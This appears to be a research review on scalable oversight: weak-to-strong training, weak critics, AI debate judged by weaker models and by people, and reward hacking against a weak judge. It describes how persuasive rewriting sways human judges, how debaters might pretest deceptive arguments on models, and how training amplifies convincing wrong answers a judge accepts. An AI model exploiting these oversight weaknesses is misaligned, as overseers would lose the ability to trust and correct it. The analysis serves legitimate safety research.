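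The filter caught the weak teacher's errors rather than the strong student's, and it needed correct answers to learn from. On the knowledge tests, 98% of the labels it kept were correct. It was less reliable on harder material. When the network learned from a standard set of mathematics problems and then scored answers to olympiad-level ones, only 69% of the labels it kept were correct. It also worked less well when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

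### Criticism in place of labels

A weak model may be able to comment usefully on an answer it couldn't have produced. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. The criticism could be as general as a suggestion to check a boundary case.

With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following explicit instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions. When the model had 16 attempts at each science question and any correct attempt counted as a success, its score rose more, from 83.8% to 90.4%. But a user would still have to work out which attempt was correct.

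Some of the improvement may have come from the chance to revise, since the comparison model answered without revising. Even bad criticism helped on the instruction test. The researchers reused criticisms that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. With 16 attempts, the model scored 88.0% with these criticisms, compared with 90.8% with ordinary ones and 77.8% with none. On the science questions, the bad criticisms gave no benefit.

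Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to give, without seeing the criticism, the answers it would give after reading it. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on the instruction test and, with a smaller model, from 38.2% to 42.7% on a set of science questions. The higher figures are the peaks reached during training. By the end, accuracy on the science questions had fallen back to 39.3%, and choosing when to stop training would again require an answer key.

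The researchers also used correct answers to select criticisms for training. They kept a criticism only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, so the weak critic didn't have to recognise a correct answer itself.

### When weak supervision fails to teach reasoning

If weak supervision mostly draws out existing skills, it should fail when the student lacks them. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found such a pattern in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, where a model tries each problem several times and earns a reward for each correct final answer. They weakened the supervision by using very few problems, putting wrong answers in the answer key, or replacing the key with a signal derived from the model's own outputs. No weaker model supplied the labels, so the experiments test the proposed mechanism rather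 than supervision by a weaker model.

Qwen models, which had seen a lot of mathematics in their initial training, improved on mathematics and science under all three conditions. Llama models generally didn't, and Qwen models also had trouble with puzzles about graphs, which are rare in training data. When a small Qwen model was trained on only eight mathematics problems, its reward kept rising for about 300 steps. By then, its accuracy on a separate test had risen by 29.7 points. A Llama model reached nearly its maximum reward after 55 steps, by which time its test accuracy had risen by 10.8 points. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because only the Llama model had already been through instruction training.

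Rahman and colleagues found that the Llama model was memorising the training problems, although someone watching only the training reward would have thought it was learning faster. When they put wrong answers in the key for half or more of the problems, the model did worse on new problems, but its training reward was much the same as with a correct key. The models that failed also tended to reach correct answers through steps that didn't support them, which a supervisor who checked only the final answers would have missed.

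A Llama model improved under all three kinds of weak supervision if it was fine-tuned on written-out reasoning before the reinforcement learning, but not if it was fine-tuned on final solutions to the same problems. Further pretraining on mathematics increased the benefit. This supports the view that the difference between models came from what they had already learned, and it means someone had to supply good training material before the weak supervision could work.

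### What a high PGR says about catching failures

A high PGR shows that the strong model used much of its capability despite the supervisor's mistakes, but not that the supervisor can recognise the strong model's remaining mistakes.

Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy. A student trained on its labels reaches 90%, and training on correct answers would have given 95%, so the PGR is 0.8. Suppose also that the student copied 80 of its 100 mistakes from the supervisor. If the supervisor checks the student's work against its own answers, it accepts those 80 mistakes and catches the other 20, a false acceptance rate of 80%. It also rejects the 220 answers where the student is right and the supervisor is wrong, so more than nine in ten of its rejections are mistaken.

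Better training can make this worse. If the student stops making the 20 mistakes of its own, the PGR rises to 0.88 and the supervisor catches none of the mistakes that remain. The training removes errors that the student didn't learn from the labels, but leaves the systematic errors it did learn, which the supervisor also makes.

The student is now the better judge, so it could take over the checking. Burns and colleagues hope that weak supervision will eventually produce reward models and safety classifiers more capable than the people who supervised them. But their results were poorest on reward modelling, and they didn't test whether such a judge would stay accurate when another model trains to satisfy it. They also list estimating the student's error rate without correct labels as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a supervisor might not know whether a student is right 90% of the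 time or 70%.

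## A weaker model judging code and logic with a critic's help

A judge that compares a strong model's answers with its own will miss any mistakes they both make. It might do better if another model pointed out what was wrong with an answer. Researchers first tested this with debates, and the early results seemed to conflict.

### Why earlier experiments disagreed

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used reading questions from QuALITY, a test also used in the 2022 sandwiching experiment. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the text.

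| Accuracy with the story hidden | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. But the debaters' only advantage over the judges was that they had read the story. Such a debate may help judges mainly by showing them quotations from the story, which would not help a judge who has all the evidence but can't work out what follows from it.

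Kenton and colleagues tested both situations across nine tasks. Most judges that couldn't see the source text again did better with debate than alone, but better yet when they could read the text themselves. On questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate gave little or no advantage over answering alone. GPT-3.5 improved slightly as a judge, and Gemini Pro 1.0 didn't improve significantly. Debate did beat consultancy on these questions, but the researchers note that consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

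They also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have given itself. Judges found the consultant about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges rejected the wrong answers much more often but accepted slightly fewer correct ones.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. Larger models wrote better criticisms, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that model critics caught more bugs in code than paid reviewers but also invented some. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critics did alone and invented fewer.

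In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results for debate on code and puzzles. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons. In one coding experiment, two models each proposed a solution. The judge endorsed wrong solutions 90% of the time after a debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw only the solutions. They thought the judge was too ready to believe that one of two confident debaters must be right. They later blamed faulty coding tasks, after a review found problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140. Those faults wouldn't explain why debate also did worse in some comparisons on grid puzzles.

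### From answer to verdict

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which a critic helps a judge who can already see everything. Their version of debate has four steps:

1. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem.
2. The same strong model, acting as critic, reads the solution, says whether it is correct and gives reasons. It is free to agree.
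3. The proposer and the critic each make two speeches. In each round they write at the same time, so neither can see the other's latest speech.
4. A weaker model, the judge, reads all of this and decides whether the solution is correct.

In consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution. The experimenters don't tell anyone which side to take, so consultancy is a fairer comparison here than in the earlier experiments. They also tested two shorter versions, one where the judge sees only the problem and the solution, and one where it also sees the critic's first assessment but no speeches.

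The code problems were 976 programming-competition tasks from CodeContests+, where a correct solution must pass hidden tests. The logic problems were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

| Problems | Proposer and critic | Judge | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone |
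|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% |

The gaps on code are modest, about 9 to 13 points. On the puzzles they are 32 and 50 points.

### Scoring the verdicts

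Most of the solutions were correct, and hearing only the proposer's side tends to make a judge accept more of them. Accuracy would therefore favour consultancy even if the judge caught few wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues used *macro-F1* instead, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and wrong solutions:

- F1 for correct solutions = 2 × (correct ones accepted) / (2 × (correct ones accepted) + all mistakes)
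- F1 for wrong solutions = 2 × (wrong ones rejected) / (2 × (wrong ones rejected) + all mistakes)
- Macro-F1 = the average of the two

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the same work, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal calculate that a judge that accepted every solution from Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The macro-F1 is low because the judge's F1 for wrong solutions would be zero.

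A commenter on the post worried that macro-F1 might favour debate because, among judges that guess at random, it gives a higher score to one that accepts half the solutions than to one that accepts nearly all of them. Elasky and colleagues replied with a check on the larger Qwen pairing. Two judges that guessed at random, but accepted solutions as often as the real judge did in debate and in consultancy, would differ by only about one point (0.01). The actual difference was 14 points. On the three pairings where debate helped, they also calculated gains of 13 to 14 points in balanced accuracy, the measure that Collot and colleagues recommend. The gains in ordinary accuracy were 8 to 11 points, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the result.

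### Where the critic helped

The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for each pairing.

| Strong model / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's assessment | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
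| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on the first three pairings. The gain on the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, so the researchers put the overall range at 7 to 16 points. The other two pairings showed no significant difference, although the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

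On the three pairings that improved, the judge also accepted fewer wrong solutions under debate than under consultancy. These false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while false rejections changed by less than 3 points. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted, fell much further because most solutions were correct. The approximate rates below are calculated from the shares that Elasky and colleagues report.

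| False acceptance rate | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 49% | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 70% | 47% |

This is a large improvement, but even with a critic the judges passed between about a fifth and a half of the wrong solutions.

The comparison with consultancy also doesn't show that, in the Opus pairing, the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 without helping it catch more failures than it caught unaided. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it wrongly rejected many correct answers to puzzles it couldn't solve itself. Adding the critic's assessment raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33.3 percentage points, but also raised its acceptance of wrong ones by 8.5 points. The second increase is about four of 47 wrong solutions and could be chance.

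### One criticism was enough

Most of debate's gain came from the critic's first assessment. On the three pairings that improved, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. The speeches changed more of the 4-billion-parameter judge's verdicts, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but macro-F1 didn't improve.

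This fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that extra rounds made no significant difference. It also makes the method cheaper. For the larger Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues estimate that a full debate costs 5.9 cents per problem and a single assessment 2.1 cents, not counting the cost of producing the solution. For the Opus pairing, they estimate $1.55 and $0.76.

Giving the judge more text from the proposer's side didn't have the same effect. The researchers tested both Qwen pairings with two consultants, each defending its own solution. The larger judge did no better than with one consultant, and the smaller judge did worse.

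All these results concern verdicts on existing solutions. The experiment didn't use the verdicts to train the debaters, and later speeches might matter more if developers did.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Elasky and colleagues propose a two-part condition. First, the critic must tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the solution. Second, the judge must check the critic's claim against the problem instead of just summarising the claim.

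In every pairing, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but two pairings still showed no gain. The strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and gave the right verdict on 76% to 91% of the solutions. In the two pairings without a gain, the judges could already sort the solutions about as well as the critic, or better.

Two code problems illustrate the second part. One asked for a tree, a branching structure in which every point except the top one hangs from another. For each point, the solver counts that point and everything below it, and the counts must add up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program treated 3 and 4 as possible. When the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, saw only the solution, it tried the problem's examples and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the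 minimum, the judge tried its own case of three points and a total of 3, found that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

In the other problem, the correct output for an input of 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic identified this input, although it got the program's output wrong. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge dismissed the criticism and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

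### Measuring both parts before use

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic and judge on a small set of problems with known answers before relying on them. The strong model solves the problems, and the judge and the critic separately mark each solution as correct or wrong. Comparing their macro-F1 scores tests the first part of the condition. To test the second part, the judge marks the solutions again after seeing the critic's assessments. A reviewer then reads some of the judge's verdicts and notes whether it worked through the problem, for instance by tracing the program on an input, or just repeated the critic.

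In the experiment, the reviewer, Claude Opus, answered a fixed list of questions about each transcript. The checking rates below cover only correct verdicts. The catch rates and the critics' scores follow from the shares of correct and incorrect verdicts in the paper.

| | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | gpt-oss-120B / 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions the judge catches alone | 36% | 60% |
| Wrong solutions the critic catches | 73% | 47% |
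| Judge's macro-F1 alone | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Critic's macro-F1 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Judge checks the work, solution only | 94% | 67% |
| Judge checks the work, critic's assessment added | 97% | 16% |
| Judge's macro-F1 with the critic's assessment | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The Qwen pairing passes both tests because its critic scores about 0.2 higher than the judge, and the judge checks the work in nearly every correct verdict. The gpt-oss pairing fails both because its critic is worse than the judge, and the judge mostly stops checking the work once it receives a critique. A developer with these figures would use the critic only in the Qwen pairing.

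The test set can't be too small. Of 100 solutions from the Qwen proposer, about 26 would be wrong, so the critic's catch rate of 73% would be uncertain by about 17 points in either direction. A sample of that size might be enough to detect an advantage as large as Qwen's, but not a slight one.

### How much the judge contributes

On the three pairings that improved, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer who ignored the judge and used the critic's verdicts would have done about as well. In their forum post, Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping", even though they had prompted it to verify the solution independently.

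They give some evidence for this. On the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases of each kind that it identifies) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop probably reflects harder problems, since critics make more mistakes on those.

This is hard to reconcile with a judge that checked the work in 97% of its correct verdicts. Perhaps the judge did check, but only in the ways the critic suggested, and so usually agreed with it. Or the reviewing model may have counted reasoning that only looked like checking. No person has yet verified its classifications. The contrast between Qwen and gpt-oss is large enough that it would remain even if a fair number of them were wrong, but the evidence for the second part of the condition is weaker than for the first.

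The critic was also the same model as the proposer, so much of the error-catching came from a strong model assessing its own solutions. It was told to treat the exercise as a collaborative review. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also thought the setup was closer to a grader with extra steps than to a debate between opponents, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial. The experiment shows that a weak judge can benefit from a strong critic that is trying to be accurate, but it doesn't test a critic trying to get a bad solution accepted.

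Even these cooperative critics sometimes invented faults. On code, they disagreed with a correct solution in 3.0% to 10.7% of all cases, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% on the puzzles. In one case, the critic skipped a step that updated a counter while tracing a correct program, then repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic can easily make a false account of a program plausible to a judge that can't run it, whereas a false rule for a grid puzzle can quickly be checked against the examples.

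The judge could also invent faults. Qwen3.5-35B once rejected a correct program that both the proposer and the critic had endorsed. It claimed that the program overwrote the last item in a list, but the line just before the supposed error prevented this.

### How far five pairings can support the condition

Replacing the judge while keeping the same solutions and criticisms gives some further support for the condition. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with Qwen3.5-122B, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. When they also used the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The judge's scores hardly changed in debate but rose without a critic, so the critic had less to add.

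But there were only five pairings, and the researchers describe the condition as a hypothesis. The three pairings that gained were also the most capable, so some other difference in ability could explain the result. In those three, the critic was better than the judge and the judge checked carefully. Neither was true in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether both parts of the condition are necessary.

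A critic may not always need to score higher than the judge, since it could still notice errors that the judge misses. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge alone caught 60% of the wrong solutions and the critic caught 47%. If their misses had been independent, at least one of them would have caught about 79%. But when the judge saw the critic's assessment, it caught only about 54%. Their errors may have been too similar for the critic to add much, since both models came from the same family, as in every other pairing. Or the critic may have offered useful information that the judge failed to check. Testing critics and judges from different families would help distinguish these explanations.

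In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three pairings on mathematics problems. Debate beat consultancy significantly on two of them, including the gpt-oss pairing that had shown no gain on code. But for gpt-oss, consultancy had lowered the judge's macro-F1 from 0.750 with the solution alone to 0.682, and debate only brought it back to 0.746. On the larger Qwen pairing, adding the critic's assessment raised macro-F1 from 0.641 with the solution alone to 0.709. A developer deciding whether to add a critic should compare it with both consultancy and a judge that sees only the solution.

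All of these tasks have answers that a program can check. Elasky and colleagues hope a critic could also help with work such as designing experiments, by turning a vague overall judgement into specific objections, but they haven't tested this. The recommended check before use would also be harder for such work, because it needs a sample that someone has already graded correctly.

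## People judging debates between AI systems

Elasky and colleagues used models as judges. Human judges may already hold a view on the question, and an argument's wording may sway them regardless of whether the argument is true. Two papers from October 2026 each tested one of these problems. In the first, people became more accurate after reading a debate, although about half had started with a false belief about the topic. In the second, rewriting one side's speeches moved verdicts towards that side, whether it was right or wrong.

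### From human debaters to persuasive models

Debate helped human judges in an experiment where people also did the debating. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, and judges saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = .04).

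When GPT-4 did the arguing, the difference disappeared, and judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time.

A group at New York University then tested debate with a wider gap in ability between judges and debaters. Five people who couldn't program had to say which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, while GPT-4 Turbo, and later Claude 3 Opus, argued for the answers. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. On easy problems they couldn't get the models to argue competently for the wrong output, and on harder ones the models made too many mistakes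 on either side. They didn't count this as evidence against debate, because a dishonest model advising alone in a consultancy rarely fooled the judges, so an opponent had little to correct.

Models have since become much better at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than skilled humans, including world championship debaters, and more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for a charity. Their advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, because coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. This skill can be used to argue for true or false claims, so it matters for oversight whether an equally persuasive opponent cancels it out.

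### Changing people's minds about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded the beliefs of 507 people before and after they read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about.

Participants first chose between two general claims, for instance about whether humans have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two narrower statements and said how confident they were. In this example, the statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and that it funded exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable. Two copies of Claude debated the narrower statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words per speech, and the participant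 chose again. In consultancy, one copy defended either the true or the false statement, and the participant could question it.

| | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote of three | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

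The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, adjusted here for the number of tests. In the third row, it is for the difference between the final accuracy and the 50% expected from guessing.

Of the 54 people who chose the false statement before the debate, 19 switched to the true one. Only 4 of the 38 who began with the true statement switched. In consultancy, 16 of the 39 people who began with the false statement switched, as did 18 of the 41 who began with the true one, so Claude was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. Confidence rose more in consultancy (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than in debate (from 58 to 68), although only debate improved accuracy.

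After the debate, 35 of the 54 people who initially believed the false statement still believed it. The final accuracies for debate and consultancy, 57.6% and 48.8%, are also close enough that the difference could be due to chance in groups of this size.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, because final accuracy was nearly the same in both debate groups. But the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on the related questions runs from 49% to 67%, so debate may have left people no better than guessing on them. Failing to find a difference between two small groups also doesn't show that debate worked equally well in both.

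The vote needs similar caution because the researchers simulated it. After the experiment, they grouped participants who had read the same debate into threes and calculated what each group would have decided. Weighting the votes by confidence produced 47 correct groups, only two more than a simple majority did. In the 36 groups where most members had started with the false general belief, the weighted vote was still right only 44.4% of the time.

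### Starting below a coin toss

The debate group's initial accuracy was 41.3%, worse than guessing, partly because of the study's design. Carro and colleagues wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft don't exist, for instance, will naturally doubt that a government banned them. Where necessary, they also removed participants at random so that each group had about as many people with the false belief as with the true one.

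A group that starts below 50% accuracy can improve without learning anything. If the debate had only confused people and made them guess again, their accuracy would have risen from 41% towards 50%, a rise of up to 9 points, or about half of the observed gain.

Two other groups of people help to separate guessing from learning. They read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it, one group with other people and the other with two models. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first of these groups and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the second, but neither change was significant. Across these two groups and the original one, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate than the original group's 16 points.

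Guessing can't explain it either. Across the three groups, 35% of the people who began wrong switched, compared with 16% of those who began right. If people had just been guessing again, both rates would have been about the same, so the debates must have given them some information about which side was right.

Among people who talked to each other afterwards, accuracy changed little, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

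### Why the model judges gained less

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to models weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 on standard tests. In one version, the models used whatever they already knew. In the other, the researchers told each model which general belief to hold, true in half the cases and false in the rest, so that it would start out about as accurate as the people.

| Judge | Using its own knowledge | With a prescribed belief |
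|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Among models using their own knowledge, only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy was significant (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's fall was not quite significant (p = .068), and its accuracy fell by a similar amount in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041).

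The difference between Sonnet 4 and the human judges depends heavily on how accurate each was before the debate. In the human debate group, about 35% of the wrong answers became right and 11% of the right answers became wrong. If those rates applied to a judge that started at 85% accuracy, it would lose about 9 percentage points and gain only 5, leaving it at about 81%. That is roughly what happened to Sonnet 4. The calculation is only rough, because people who start at 85% might be less likely to abandon right answers. But it shows that a debate can improve one judge's accuracy and reduce another's even if both respond to the arguments in the same way.

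Starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the results. When the researchers prescribed a belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly, but GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4 hardly changed overall. Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when its prescribed belief was true and slightly less accurate when it was false. These results may partly reflect how the models follow instructions, since the prompt told them to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

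Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. The models had probably seen this information in training, while most participants hadn't. The researchers also cite Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only if it can judge answers better than the judge can. But a large gap between debater and judge did not guarantee a benefit. The smallest judge, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

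Adding more model judges didn't reliably help either. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the accuracy of panels of seven copies of Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels used several models and gave each judge a different personal background, so either difference could have caused the improvement.

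Sonnet 4 was still right 78.9% of the time after its accuracy had fallen, compared with 57.6% for people who had read a debate. A developer who had to choose one of them to check these particular answers would catch more errors with the model, although the paper's title could give the impression that people are the better judges.

### Rewriting one side of a detective story

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, both debaters argued in much the same style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, changed the style of one side at a time. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had one model accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants read one debate without seeing the story, chose the side they thought was accusing the culprit, and earned a bonus if they were right.

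Of the 68 debates, four were unaltered, one for each story. In the other 64, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's later speeches using one of four types of technique, which relied on first impressions, length, technical language or faulty logic. The model rewrote the true side's speeches in half of these debates and the false side's in the other half.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). People chose the first speaker's side 66.9% of the time when the researchers had rewritten that side, and 49.7% of the time when they had rewritten the opponent's. The 8.6-point effect is half of this 17-point difference.

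All four types moved verdicts in the expected direction, with estimates between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself. Only 72 to 76 people saw each type, so the experiment can't show which of them work or whether some work better than others.

The comparison with the unaltered debates is less clear. The 72 people who read those chose the first speaker's side 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when the researchers had rewritten that side, so all of the apparent change came from rewriting the second speaker. With so few people in the unaltered group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from rewriting the first speaker.

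Liu and colleagues also selected the rewritten debates for their effect on six language models acting as judges. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate for rewrites that had already swayed at least one model, and ordinary differences in style might have less effect. However, anyone who wants to mislead human judges could easily test arguments on models in the same way.

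There are other reasons for caution. The statistical test treats the 369 verdicts as independent, although they concern only four stories. The study's preregistered plan also didn't include the reading-speed limit that accounted for 29 of the 31 exclusions.

The study also reports that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may simply have been harder to solve.

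### Noticing the manipulation

Only 88 of the 297 people who had read a rewritten debate correctly named the altered side when asked after their verdict. Those 88 had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the manipulation may have protected them, or people may have been more willing to call a side biased after deciding against it.

Recognizing the altered side didn't make people more accurate. Those who named it were right 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. The altered side was correct in about half the debates, so a judge who distrusts it will reject good arguments along with bad ones.

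Judges' confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. Carro and colleagues, however, found that accuracy rose from 61% to 74% when they kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An overseer who sent only low-confidence verdicts to an expert would therefore do fairly well on Carro's science questions and badly on Liu's detective stories.

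Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right in 43 of 56 cases. Most of these cases came from the two easier stories, and in the rewritten debates these participants chose the side with the altered speeches 69% of the time. Attention to evidence may help people find the truth, but here it didn't stop them from choosing that side.

### How both results can hold

Carro and colleagues measured how far verdicts moved towards the truth, averaged over many debates. Liu and colleagues measured how far they moved towards whichever side had used a technique. A judge's verdicts can move towards the truth on average and still favour the side that used the technique.

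An average can hide the second effect completely. Judging from Liu and colleagues' figures, people were right about 51% of the time in both the unaltered and the rewritten debates. In the rewritten debates, they were right about 60% of the time when the true side's speeches had been rewritten, but only about 43% when the false side's had. The gain and the loss cancelled out because the researchers rewrote each side equally often.

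A debater trying to get a false answer accepted wouldn't keep to that balance. In Carro and colleagues' three debate groups combined, accuracy rose by about 10 points to 58.6%. If the debater arguing for the false answer could lower that by 8.6 points, accuracy would fall to 50%, erasing most of the gain. If the debater arguing for the true answer used the same techniques equally well, the loss might disappear. The 58.6% and the 8.6 points come from different tasks, so the subtraction only gives a sense of their relative size.

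Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters defended assigned statements, so the results describe average performance, not the worst a debater could do. They cite theoretical work in which systematic errors by the judge let a dishonest debater win. Liu and colleagues told the models to use the techniques and didn't test whether models would learn them on their own. They also had no group that judged the stories without a debate, so their results don't show whether debate helped or harmed accuracy on those cases.

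Judges of the detective debates also had no outside facts to help them decide, because both sides had to stick to the facts of the story and could disagree only about what those facts meant. In the science debates, one speaker could name the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that carried paying passengers, and a participant who had heard of it would have strong reason to change their mind. Style may matter less where a single fact can settle the question. Neither experiment tested this, because nobody rewrote the science debates and the detective debates had no such facts.

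## Strong models trained to satisfy a weaker judge

In the debate experiments so far, the judge's verdicts did not affect what the models did next. When reinforcement learning uses the verdicts as the reward, a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same reward as a right one, so the model learns to give more answers like it.

A judge can do well on a fixed set of answers and still fail as a source of reward, because training changes the answers it has to judge. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better. Weak-to-strong training on fixed labels carries less of this risk, because the student can't search for new answers that the labeller would wrongly approve.

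### How selection finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose a model answers 69% of questions correctly. Another 30% of its answers contain ordinary mistakes, and 1% are wrong but very convincing. The judge accepts 60% of the right answers, 20% of the ordinary mistakes and 90% of the convincing ones. In each round of training, the model shifts towards what the judge accepted:

new share = old share × acceptance rate for that kind of answer / overall acceptance rate

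The judge accepts 48.3% of all answers at the start, so after one round the share of convincing wrong answers is 1% × 0.90 / 0.483, or about 1.9%.

| Rounds of selection | Right answers | Convincing wrong answers | Judge approval | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0% | 1.0% | 48.3% | 22% |
| 1 | 85.7% | 1.9% | 55.6% | 29% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 4.6% | 60.8% | 73% |
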